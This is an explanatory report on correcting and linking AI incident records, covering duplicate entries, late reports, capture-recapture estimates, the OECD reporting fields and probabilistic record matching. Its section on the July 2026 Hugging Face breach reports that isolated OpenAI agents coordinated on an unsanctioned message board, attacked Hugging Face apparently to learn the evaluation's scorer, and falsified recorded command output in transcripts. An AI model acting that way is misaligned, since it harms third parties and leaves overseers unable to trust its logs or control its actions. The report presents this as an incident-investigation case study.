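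Congress may add a federal duty to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, has included incident reporting since its introduction in July 2026. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published on 1 December, expresses cautious optimism that whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting to Congress could attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. If reports went only to Congress, analysts outside it might see no more than they do now.

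Any of these changes will raise the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. An analyst comparing 2026 with 2027 should note when each rule took effect and also classify the later reports under the earlier criteria. If there were 10 reports in 2026 and 60 in 2027, but only 11 of the 60 would have qualified under the old rule, the analyst should compare 11 with 10. If reports jump on the day a law takes effect and most of the added cases are mild, the law is a more likely cause than the models.

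## Correcting incident counts for missing, late and duplicate reports

Many of the reports that these laws require will go only to officials, so outside analysts will keep relying on public collections such as AIID and AIM. Counts from those collections can be too high because one event can have several entries, or too low because some events are missing or added years late. Self-driving cars are a rare case where analysts can see how large the error is, because California requires companies to report collisions.

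### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit an article to AIID, and human editors decide where it belongs. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat an article as evidence and an incident as the event behind it. Editors therefore add a second newspaper's story, a lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing entry. They open a new entry only for a specific event that involved harm or near harm and that, in their judgment, probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system. A failure stopped by the system's own safeguard usually doesn't qualify as near harm, although the US federal guidance would count some of those cases as near-misses.

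AIM indexes similar news reports but uses software to collect the articles and group those that seem to cover the same event. If two articles describe one lawsuit differently, AIM can list it twice. In the self-harm search described earlier, 81 of AIM's 85 full matches were duplicates or composite entries.

Both collections favour widely covered events. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, early contributors searched Google for key words and opened the promising links on the first three pages of results. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the database, notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or sensational.

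News coverage in English is probably also more likely to be submitted, because contributors mostly submit what they can read. In late September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed five recent entries. Four had American or Australian sources, and one had a Swiss source in German. This is consistent with a bias toward English, but five entries are far too few to measure it.

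The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a set of rules that grows over time, so editors might accept a story today that they would have rejected in 2019. Some of the growth in entries could come from the changes in the rules.

### Harms that don't divide into events

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes those that editors found hardest to handle. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm was first involved or when the harm ended. Editors could justify recording the scandal as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

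Repeated failures cause a similar problem. One AIID entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports on such accidents often lack the technical details that would distinguish them, so AIID's editors can't always split them up. They have proposed recording "variants", which are distinct incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Variants would help to count the cases when a chatbot error affects thousands of people, but only if someone reports each case.

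AIID's October 2026 guide allows a disinformation campaign and one of its events to have separate entries if both are useful. For example, AIID has one entry for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, in a Russian campaign. Separate entries help people searching for either the campaign or the event, but anyone adding up entries may count the same deepfake twice.

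Some missing information can't be recovered. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company running a system may have lost its logs or never had adequate ones, so mandatory reporting would still leave gaps. They recommend recording which facts are known and which are only likely. One of AIID's classification schemes does this, so analysts can check whether a result still holds without the doubtful cases.

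### Counting events instead of entries

The simplest precaution is to count incidents rather than reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, uses AIID data with 565 reports on 75 self-driving incidents and 1,114 reports on 296 deepfake incidents, or 7.5 and 3.8 reports per incident. Someone counting reports would conclude that there were about half as many self-driving incidents as deepfake incidents, when the database has only about a quarter as many.

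To correct for duplicate incident entries, the analyst can read a random sample and search the whole collection for other entries about the same events. An entry with no duplicates counts as 1, each entry in a pair as 1/2, and each entry in a group of three as 1/3. Multiplying the average of these values by the total number of entries gives an estimate of the number of distinct events.

Suppose a collection has 200 entries and the analyst checks 50. If 30 stand alone, 14 belong to pairs and 6 belong to groups of three, counting each entry as one divided by the size of its group gives a total of 30 + 7 + 2 = 39. That averages 0.78 per entry, which implies about 156 events in the full collection. The analyst should replace each composite entry with the events it describes, if the articles identify them, and otherwise leave it out and say so.

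When AIID's editors merge duplicate entries, they redirect the retired number to the surviving one, but a copy downloaded before the merge still contains both entries. The analyst should record the download date and check important entries against the live site.

### A test against California's collision reports

Removing duplicates does nothing about events that never reached the news. To see how much those matter, Abraham and colleagues borrowed an idea from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments couldn't trust the exact case counts, so they based decisions on broad phases of the outbreak. The paper defines six phases for AI harms:

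| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, possibly because nobody noticed any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continuing at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
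| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working controls |

Each phase calls for a different response. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but order audits for one that is expanding.

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues treated these collision reports as the closest approximation to the truth. They used software to assign a phase to each month, once from the AI Incident Database's incidents and once from the state's collisions, and compared the results.

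The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months, in case the news was late, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months.

Some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, allows for this:

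kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each series uses each label, and here it was 9.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

AIID's count also did not show a large drop in reported collisions. Cruise, one of the two companies with the most collisions, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but AIID's count of self-driving incidents rose slightly in the following months, probably because the suspension drew so much coverage.

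### Problems with the comparison

The paper gives the comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025, or 85 months, but those dates span only 74 months. The percentages fit 85 months, since 13 matches out of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. The position of the Cruise suspension in the state's series suggests that the data did start in January 2019. In that case, 85 months would run to January 2026, eleven months after the AIID data ended. If those extra months were counted as months without incidents, removing them would raise kappa only to about 0.07.

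Part of the disagreement between the two records would remain even if journalists covered every Californian collision, because the records cover different things. The AIID set includes incidents outside California and some that weren't collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state's record had at least one in every month, so the two could not have agreed in those 46. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% by chance. AIID may therefore contain a little information about the true phase, but not enough to rely on.

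When counts are this small, a single news story can change which phase a month is assigned to. AIID averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a month with one incident is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The cut-off between the two endemic phases is close to that value. Setting it at 0.5 instead of anything lower moves 26 of the 128 months in the full series from "unmitigated" to "mitigated".

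Even so, AIID misses most collisions. California's record has 793 reports, while AIID has 75 incidents from a longer period and a wider area, so AIID can't have captured more than about a tenth. If that share were constant, AIID would still show the trend, but the weak correlation and the Cruise example suggest that it changes over time.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the number of AIID incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles, and the monthly rate drifted downwards. They take this as a sign that more driving, not more danger per mile, explains the number of incidents. But these figures can't show that the cars became safer. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), since a flat rate would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.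 The incidents also come from several states, while the miles come only from California.

### Whether experts do better than the statistics

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software can't determine the phase from AIID alone and that experts have to interpret the data. The conference abstract of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes the stronger claim that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

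The evidence for this is a single reading of the data by the authors. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and focused on California. They identified three turning points from AIID's reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its exit in October 2023.

The authors made this reading in retrospect, when they already knew what had happened to Cruise and had the state's data in the same paper. The dates also fit that data only loosely. The first falls before the comparison begins. The other two are six and two months away from the nearest breaks that the software found in the state's record, which were in December 2021 and August 2023. The software's analysis of AIID placed two of the state's five breaks in the correct month.

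The reading also depends on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mainly reflect changes in how much the cars are driven. This is plausible. However, it means the experts could detect new deployments but not a decline in safety, as the paper acknowledges.

A fairer test would recruit experts who haven't seen the state's data and give them only the AIID entries up to a certain date. Each expert would name the current phase separately, and the analyst would compare their answers with the collision reports and with one another. If the experts disagreed, their judgement could hardly correct the statistics. It is reasonable to believe that software isn't enough to make these corrections, but nobody has yet shown that expert judgement would be.

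### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports, and nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. As a proxy for exposure, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them or show approval. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

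A statistical model then predicted the number of incidents each month from this proxy, from Google searches for "deepfake" and from a time trend that can accelerate. The paper defines "excess risk" as the gap between the observed and predicted numbers. Excess risk shifted upwards in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above normal for the next 43 months. The paper calls the change irreversible and links it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

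Neither Roop nor FaceFusion was public at the time of the break. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of deepfake software, dates Roop to 25 June 2023 and FaceFusion to 20 August 2023, more than a year after the break. The paper's own appendix also describes Roop as the tool behind a surge in 2023. Two older tools in the proxy don't match the timing of the break either, since *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) dates FaceSwap to 2017 and DeepFaceLab to 2018.

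The date of the break isn't secure in any case. Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with other half-lives for the stars. The break moved to February 2022 with 6 or 12 months, and to September 2021 when they re-ran it with 24. When they allowed more breaks, none of them fell in March 2022:

| Period | Incidents per month | Excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
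| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

March 2022 falls in a 15-month period with only about ten incidents, too few to show in which month a change happened. In the last period, excess risk is back near its average, although the number of incidents has doubled. The claim of 43 months without recovery depends on averaging the last period with the one before it.

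Excess risk is also not a rate of harm per use. The definition subtracts one logarithm from another, and the exposure cancels out:

excess risk = log(observed / exposure) − log(predicted / exposure) = log(observed / predicted)

The stars matter only through the prediction, which already includes an accelerating trend. A value near zero therefore means that incidents are growing about as fast as predicted, not that deepfakes have become safer.

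Stars have other weaknesses as a proxy. A person can star a tool without ever using it, and the proxy leaves out commercial websites, where one person can make thousands of deepfakes. News about a deepfake may itself lead people to star the tool. The eight tools were also chosen from those popular in December 2025, which could leave out tools that mattered in 2019 but have since disappeared.

The proxy can show roughly when programmers' interest in these tools grew, but it isn't good enough to calculate a rate, date the break to a particular month or support a claim about cause. The plain counts are better evidence. They show that reported deepfake incidents rose about tenfold at the start of 2023, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that some of that rise could reflect journalists and AIID's contributors paying more attention to generative AI.

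### Correcting for late reports

In most collections, the latest months look quieter than they were because some reports haven't arrived yet. Estimating the current total from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, sums up the experience with AI incidents as "possible" but "super hard". The basic calculation is a division:

estimated events = reports so far / share of events normally reported by now

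If 60% of events are reported within three months, 30 reports of events from three months ago imply about 50 events in total. An invented example, set at the end of September, shows how much this correction can change a trend.

| Month of event | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| July | 22 | 45% | 49 |
| August | 15 | 30% | 50 |
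| September | 5 | 10% | 50 |

The corrected counts are flat, although incidents appear to have almost stopped if we look only at the reports. The September estimate is very uncertain, because one more report would raise it by ten events. Even for June, the plausible range is about 40 to 62 from chance alone, before allowing for any error in the 60%.

Abraham and colleagues avoid extreme corrections by never multiplying a deepfake count by more than five. In this example, that limit would cut the September estimate to 25 and create a false drop. Leaving out the latest month may be better.

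The shares should come from the first report of each event, and only from events old enough to have been reported. Recent events would make reporting look too fast, since an event from last month can't yet have a delay of six months. The average delay isn't enough on its own. For self-driving incidents it was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average.

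Reporting delays can also change over time. Deepfake incidents before 2019 often took years to come to light, but the median delay since 2021 is one day. Part of this drop may come from AIID's dating rules. If editors can't establish when an event happened, they may use the date of the first report or, as a last resort, the article's publication date. The measured delay is then close to zero, however long the harm went unnoticed.

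A second delay occurs between an article's publication and the incident's entry in a database. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his wife, based on an article from October 2022. A calculation of the delay that stops at the article's date would miss nearly four years. Another September entry concerns a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. Its source cites the indictment when reporting that the attacker used ChatGPT, so that detail may have become public long after the attack.

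Counting incidents by the date they were reported rather than the date they happened can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents declined when counted by report date, but rose by about 44% every three years when counted by event date.

The analyst can check the correction by applying it to last year's download as if it were new, then comparing the estimates with the database's current counts for the same months. If the estimates are consistently too low, reporting has become slower than the assumed shares imply, or editors have been adding old cases.

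### Estimating the events that no list caught

The correction for delay only estimates how many events will eventually be reported. To estimate how many never will be, an analyst can compare two lists of reported events. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 120 events, list B has 90, and 45 are on both. List A contains half of list B's events. If list B is a fair sample, list A contains about half of all events, which makes 240 in total. The general formula is:

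estimated total = events on list A × events on list B / events on both

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Not on list A | 45 | about 75 | about 120 |
| Total | 90 | about 150 | about 240 |

The two lists together contain 165 different events, so about 75 of the estimated 240 are on neither list. Allowing for chance, the total could plausibly be between about 200 and 280.

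Missed matches and duplicates can both inflate the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise nine of the shared events, the overlap falls to 36 and the estimate rises to 300. If list A contains 20 duplicates and therefore appears to have 140 events, the estimate rises to 280. The analyst therefore has to remove duplicates first, and both lists must cover the same kind of event, place and period. The period should also be old enough for late reports to have reached both lists.

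The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for AIID and AIM because both draw on the news. Suppose 600 events happened, newspapers covered 240, and each list was a random sample of those 240. List A's 120 events would be half of the covered events, so they would include about half of list B's 90, or 45. The estimate would again be 240, which is correct for events in the news but leaves out the other 360.

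In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because dramatic events are likely to appear on both lists and dull ones on neither. Estimating deaths and minor harms separately reduces this problem. Adding another news-based collection doesn't remove it, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AIAAIC, a third public collection, as also drawing mainly on news and trade media.

A better second list would come from police files, insurance claims, hospital records or a regulator. California's collision reports would be ideal, but Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals, not individual events. Matching AIID's Californian collisions to the state's reports would show directly what share of collisions reach AIID, and whether that share is higher for collisions that injure someone than for those that only scratch a bumper.

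Analysts can combine the two corrections. In the example, list A eventually catches half of all events. Suppose it receives 60% of its reports within three months of the event. If it has 30 reports of events from three months ago, it should eventually have 50, which implies about 100 events in total. If both lists relied on the news, 100 is probably too low.

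## Matching usage, behaviour and incident records to one another

A corrected count of incidents becomes useful for assessing risk once an analyst can compare it with usage and behaviour data about the same systems. Record linkage means deciding whether entries in different datasets concern the same event, system, user or organisation. An analyst can link individual records, such as a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice and the log of that conversation, or totals, such as a sector's complaints and its volume of AI use.

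### Linking events and linking totals

Linking individual events can show which model version gave a harmful reply, which safeguards were on and what the user had asked before. With enough links, the analyst can also compare harm rates between versions or age groups. Linking totals needs much less data, only the number of harms and the number of uses for the same sector, country and period. It gives an overall rate and shows where harm and use rise together, which may be all a regulator needs to decide which sector to inspect first. But totals can't show whether the people who were harmed had been exposed to the AI system.

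That can reverse a conclusion. In this invented example, employers in two regions screen job applicants, some with AI and some without.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screened by AI | 800 | 200 |
| Discrimination complaints | 60 | 30 |
| Complaints from applicants screened by AI | 40 (5%) | 4 (2%) |
| Complaints from other applicants | 20 (10%) | 26 (3.3%) |

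The first three rows show that the region with four times as much AI screening has twice as many complaints. The last two rows, which require linking each complaint to an application, show that applicants screened by AI complained less often in both regions, so Region A has more complaints for some other reason. Concluding from the regional figures alone that applicants screened by AI complain more often would be a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

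### The fields a shared record needs

Either kind of link depends on both records containing the same fields. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a standard set for the OECD. They collected 88 criteria from four sources, including AIID and AIM, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

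Those seven are enough to understand an incident but not to link it to a log.

| Field | What it allows an analyst to link | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | The developer's tests, use of that version | Optional, free text |
| Deployment | The logs of the right company | Optional; developer and deployer share a field, and the host has none |
| Time | Log entries | Optional; date of first known occurrence |
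| Country | National totals | Optional |
| Use | Usage statistics by task or industry | Optional; lists of tasks, business functions and industries |
| Harm type | Health, police or insurance records | Mandatory |
| Severity | Counts of equally serious events | Mandatory; five levels from hazard to disaster |
| Exposure | A harm rate | None; the closest is breadth of deployment, from pilot to widespread |
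| Session or agent identifier | One conversation or one agent | None |

An incident form could require companies to give the version and date, and leave both optional for everyone else. A company's staff can look up the version, but a parent reporting a homework app has no way of knowing it, and a compulsory field would lead the parent to guess or put them off reporting. The OECD form already asks how the submitter is connected to the incident, and the framework allows national forms to make more fields mandatory.

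Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, define standard content for mandatory reports and want it to shape voluntary and citizens' reports too, so that all three can be compared. AIID uses two classification schemes, one with 70 criteria covering dates, locations and the organisations involved, and one with 18 covering a system's goals, its methods and the causes of failure. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, because either can reveal the cause of an incident. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made it unusable by changing the system. The OECD framework has fields for an agent's task and level of autonomy, but tool calls would have to go under "supporting material".

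A version field also works only if everyone writes the version the same way. Medical devices in the US have unique identifiers, kept in a Food and Drug Administration database. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cite this database as a precedent for national registries of the most capable AI models. Developers would register a model before deploying it, and incident forms and logs could then use the registry's name for it. To limit paperwork, though, the proposal groups models into families and lets developers keep details current for only the most capable ones, and developers would update entries twice a year. This is too coarse for linking records, because a registry might list the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 as one model even though they got different scores on OpenAI's self-harm tests.

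### Weighing the evidence for a match

Two records can agree on several fields by chance. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way to allow for this. For each field, the analyst estimates the probability of agreement if the records concern the same event (*m*) and the probability if they don't (*u*). The ratio *m*/*u*, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly agreement on that field supports a match.

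Imagine that a newspaper describes a harmful conversation, and that a company's log contains 100,000 sessions, one of which is that conversation.

| Field | Agrees if same event (*m*) | Agrees by chance (*u*) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Date | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Country | 98% | 20% | 4.9 |

If the fields are independent, the ratios multiply to about 2,095. This looks like overwhelming evidence, but the odds on any one session started at 1 to 99,999:

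odds after agreement = 2,095 / 99,999 ≈ 0.021

probability of a match = 0.021 / 1.021 ≈ 2%

Counting sessions gives the same answer. Of the wrong sessions, 10% match on version, 2% of those also match on date, and 20% of those also match on country. About 40 wrong sessions therefore match on all three by chance, along with at most one correct session.

Reaching 95% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 900. An unusual conversation topic could provide nearly that much. If the user asked about a medicine that comes up in one session in 1,000, and a search of the log would find the topic in 80% of true matches, the ratio is 800 and the probability rises to 94%. However, this requires a person or software to read the conversations.

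Disagreement counts as evidence too, with a ratio of (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). A different date multiplies the odds by about 0.1, so the analyst doesn't have to discard a session because a journalist reported the wrong day. Analysts usually set two cut-offs, accept pairs above the upper one, reject pairs below the lower one and have people check the rest.

Two assumptions can make a match look more probable than it is. The calculation treats the date and the model version as independent evidence. If the company ran only one version that day, agreement on the version adds no evidence once the date agrees, so the combined ratio falls to about 220 and the probability to 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the right session is in the log. If there is an even chance that the company has deleted it or that another company holds it, the probability falls from 2% to 1%.

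An analyst can estimate how many matches are false by moving every incident's date by, say, ten weeks and running the matching again. Almost any match found with the shifted dates must be wrong, so their number indicates how many false matches to expect with the real dates. If the two runs produce similar numbers of matches, most of the matches found with the real dates are coincidences.

### What a session or agent identifier adds

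A session identifier is a long random string that no two sessions share, so if both records contain it, no other field is needed to match them. Even if two identifiers agreed by chance once in a billion pairs, and copying errors spoiled 1% of true matches, agreement would give odds of about 9,900 to 1 in favour of a true match among the same 100,000 sessions.

It is hard to get the identifier into the incident record because users rarely see it and newspapers don't print it. The homework app's maker could add a "report a problem" button that automatically attaches the identifier to the complaint. A parent who later goes to a lawyer would then have a reference number.

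An agent identifier is less specific because one agent may carry out thousands of runs. If the agent accounts for 500 of the 100,000 sessions and always uses the same model in the same country, only the date can help tell its runs apart. Any one run with a matching date then has a probability of about 8% of being the run in the incident record. The analyst would still know whose agent it was, which is often what a victim needs to find out first.

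Rao and colleagues found that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. Citing earlier work, they note that hostile users can easily strip watermarks from AI-generated text, so watermarks are a poor substitute for identifiers. They also warn that even when an identifier reveals nothing about an ordinary user, the times and activities in an incident report can help a third party work out who that user was.

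### Matching news reports by their text

Most news reports contain no identifier and few structured fields, so software has to match them by comparing their text. The AI Incident Database's editors have used such software to check whether a new submission concerns an event already in the database. The database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes a neural network that returns the most similar past incident for any text.

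In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can match reports to incidents. They took 3,805 reports on 815 AIID incidents, trained several models on three quarters of the reports, and tested them on 475 others. Each model ranked the incidents by their similarity to each test report. The best model placed the right incident in its top three for 98.2% of reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard method based on shared words. With titles alone, the figure was 77.2%.

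This would work well for an editor choosing from three suggestions. Software that filed every report under the first suggestion would do a little worse, because the published scores imply that the first suggestion was right about 94% or 95% of the time. In a separate experiment with almost the same amount of training data, the top three suggestions included the right one 95.3% of the time, so the true accuracy may be a few points lower than the main published figure.

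A larger problem is that every report in the test belonged to a known incident. In real use, many reports concern new events, and a ranking still returns an old incident for each one. To use the method for linkage, an analyst would need to set a minimum similarity score and test it on reports that have no match. Too low a minimum would merge new incidents into old ones, while too high a minimum would create the duplicates that the methods in the previous section are meant to remove.

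### Matching past incidents to planned uses

A company can also link incident records to a system that hasn't yet caused harm, if it can find past incidents that resemble what it plans to do. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) describe a method that compares what the systems are for. They argue that searching by model or vendor is the least reliable method, because a popular model accumulates incidents from unrelated uses, and a product with the same risks may run on a different model.

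For Pittaras and McGregor's *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), experts labelled 41 incidents by hand, about 12% of the database at the time, with the system's goals, its technologies and the causes of failure. They marked slightly more than half of the labels as only "potential". Kornilova and her co-authors call labelling goals time-consuming and speculative.

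Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software, automated it:

1. A language model reads each incident and writes the purpose that someone could have stated for the system before deployment.
2. A language model reduces the company's description of its planned use to a similar statement, leaving out details such as data handling and review status.
3. Software converts both statements to embeddings and compares them.

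Companies can keep much of their documentation confidential, because the method needs only what they choose to put in their inventory of AI uses. Kornilova and colleagues illustrate the method with a company planning a coding assistant. The method can return an incident in which a different code-completion tool produced unlicensed code, because both tools suggest code while a programmer types.

They report no accuracy test, so the method's error rate is unknown. They name two likely sources of error: the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and AIID favours events that attracted attention from the media or academics. A search without matches is therefore no evidence that a use is safe. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors AIID, although according to the post, the company didn't pay for the post itself.

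To test the software, experts who have not seen its ranking could decide which incidents are relevant to, say, 20 planned uses. The analyst could then count how many of those incidents appear among the software's first ten results. At least two experts should judge each case, to show how often they disagree. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on the simpler task of classifying incidents.

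Matching on intended use has another weakness, because people don't always use a product as intended. The homework app's stated purpose is tutoring. If pupils also confide in it, the most relevant incidents involve companion chatbots, and a search based on tutoring could rank those low. Basing the search on summaries of actual conversations, such as Clio's, would help to find them. It would also link incident records to usage records, whereas matching on intended use only compares documents.

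### Joining the logs after the Hugging Face breach

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, two organisations held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its systems, and its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs. OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible but had not connected them to the attack.

| 2026 | Event |
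|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts a cybersecurity evaluation, and some of its agents begin to communicate on an unsanctioned message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
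| 29 July to 16 August | Outside investigators examine transcripts at OpenAI on three visits |
| 26 August | METR publishes their findings |

The source of the attack was unknown for a week after the attack ended. The delay might have been only hours if the agents had carried an identifier that they could not remove and that Hugging Face could read in its own logs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Investigators could hardly have learned this from Hugging Face's logs alone, since the evidence was in the agents' messages and written reasoning. The report does not show how OpenAI traced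 the attack, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope.

The investigators would have seen much less if OpenAI had searched using only the victim's evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion such as Hugging Face's web addresses. These covered fewer than half of the agents that took part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the name of the message board instead and provided 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300.

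METR checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. Analysts can check any linked records the same way, by sampling entries from one and counting how many have a match in the other. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If 95 entries had matches, the true share could be from about 89% to 98%.

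The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators reconstructed the action times and compared the results with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence by replacing the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but its search missed some, and more sophisticated changes would have been harder to detect. Agents may also have been able to edit the message board before OpenAI copied it, though METR thinks this is unlikely to have made a material difference. Companies should therefore keep a second copy of an agent's log where the agent can't write to it.

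The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, mainly using one of OpenAI's own models. METR warns that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its classification of what the messages were about.

### Obstacles to linking and their remedies

Rao and colleagues identified obstacles to monitoring through workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the literature by theme. This method shows what practitioners struggle with, but not how common each problem is or how much it reduces accuracy.

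One complaint was that logs are scattered across suppliers that follow no common standard. A participant wanted a shared layer for security and monitoring across all providers. Until one exists, a company can keep its suppliers' reference numbers. If the homework app stores the host's reference number for each call with the conversation, the app's maker can later ask the host about one call instead of its entire log.

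Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may rule out sharing even when the law allows it. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. One remedy is to let analysts read the records on the company's premises, as OpenAI did with METR's team, who read complete transcripts there. In exchange, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, apart from the removals described in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't inspect the transcripts, so they have to trust METR on this.

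Deleted logs can bias comparisons between models as well as shrink the sample. Suppose a host deletes prompts after 30 days, and two model versions each caused 50 reported incidents. If 10 of the first version's incidents came to light before the prompts were deleted, compared with 40 of the second's, a count of incidents linked to logs would make the second version look four times as harmful. The analyst should report the share of incidents that could be linked for each version, and treat a missing log as missing data instead of as a failed match. Companies could preserve a conversation as soon as someone complains about it, which would intrude less on privacy than storing every conversation for longer.

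For open models run on private hardware, there may be no log to preserve. A registry could record that a model's weights are public, but it would not show who runs them. Similar gaps exist inside companies, where staff with access to approved tools may still use their personal accounts. In these cases, the analyst usually has to rely on totals, using surveys to estimate exposure and victims' reports to estimate harm. Unlinked incidents should stay in a separate category, because dividing them among the models whose developers keep good logs would penalise those developers for their record-keeping.

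### Counting without pooling the data

Organisations can sometimes answer a question together without handing over their records. The FDA's Sentinel system does this to monitor the safety of medicines. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers in a common format. A coordinating centre sends each of them the same program, and they run it and return mostly totals. AI companies could use this arrangement to count, for example, conversations about self-harm and the complaints that followed within 30 days.

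The totals are less accurate than pooled records would be. A patient who changes insurers looks like two people, and the second insurer may see the side effect without knowing about the medicine. People who use several chatbots would cause the same problem. Participants may also withhold small counts to protect privacy, and this matters a great deal for rare harms. In this invented example, each company hides any count below five.

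| | Conversations | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400,000 | 8 |
| Company B | 250,000 | 5 |
| Company C | 50,000 | Fewer than 5 |
| Total | 700,000 | 13 to 17 |

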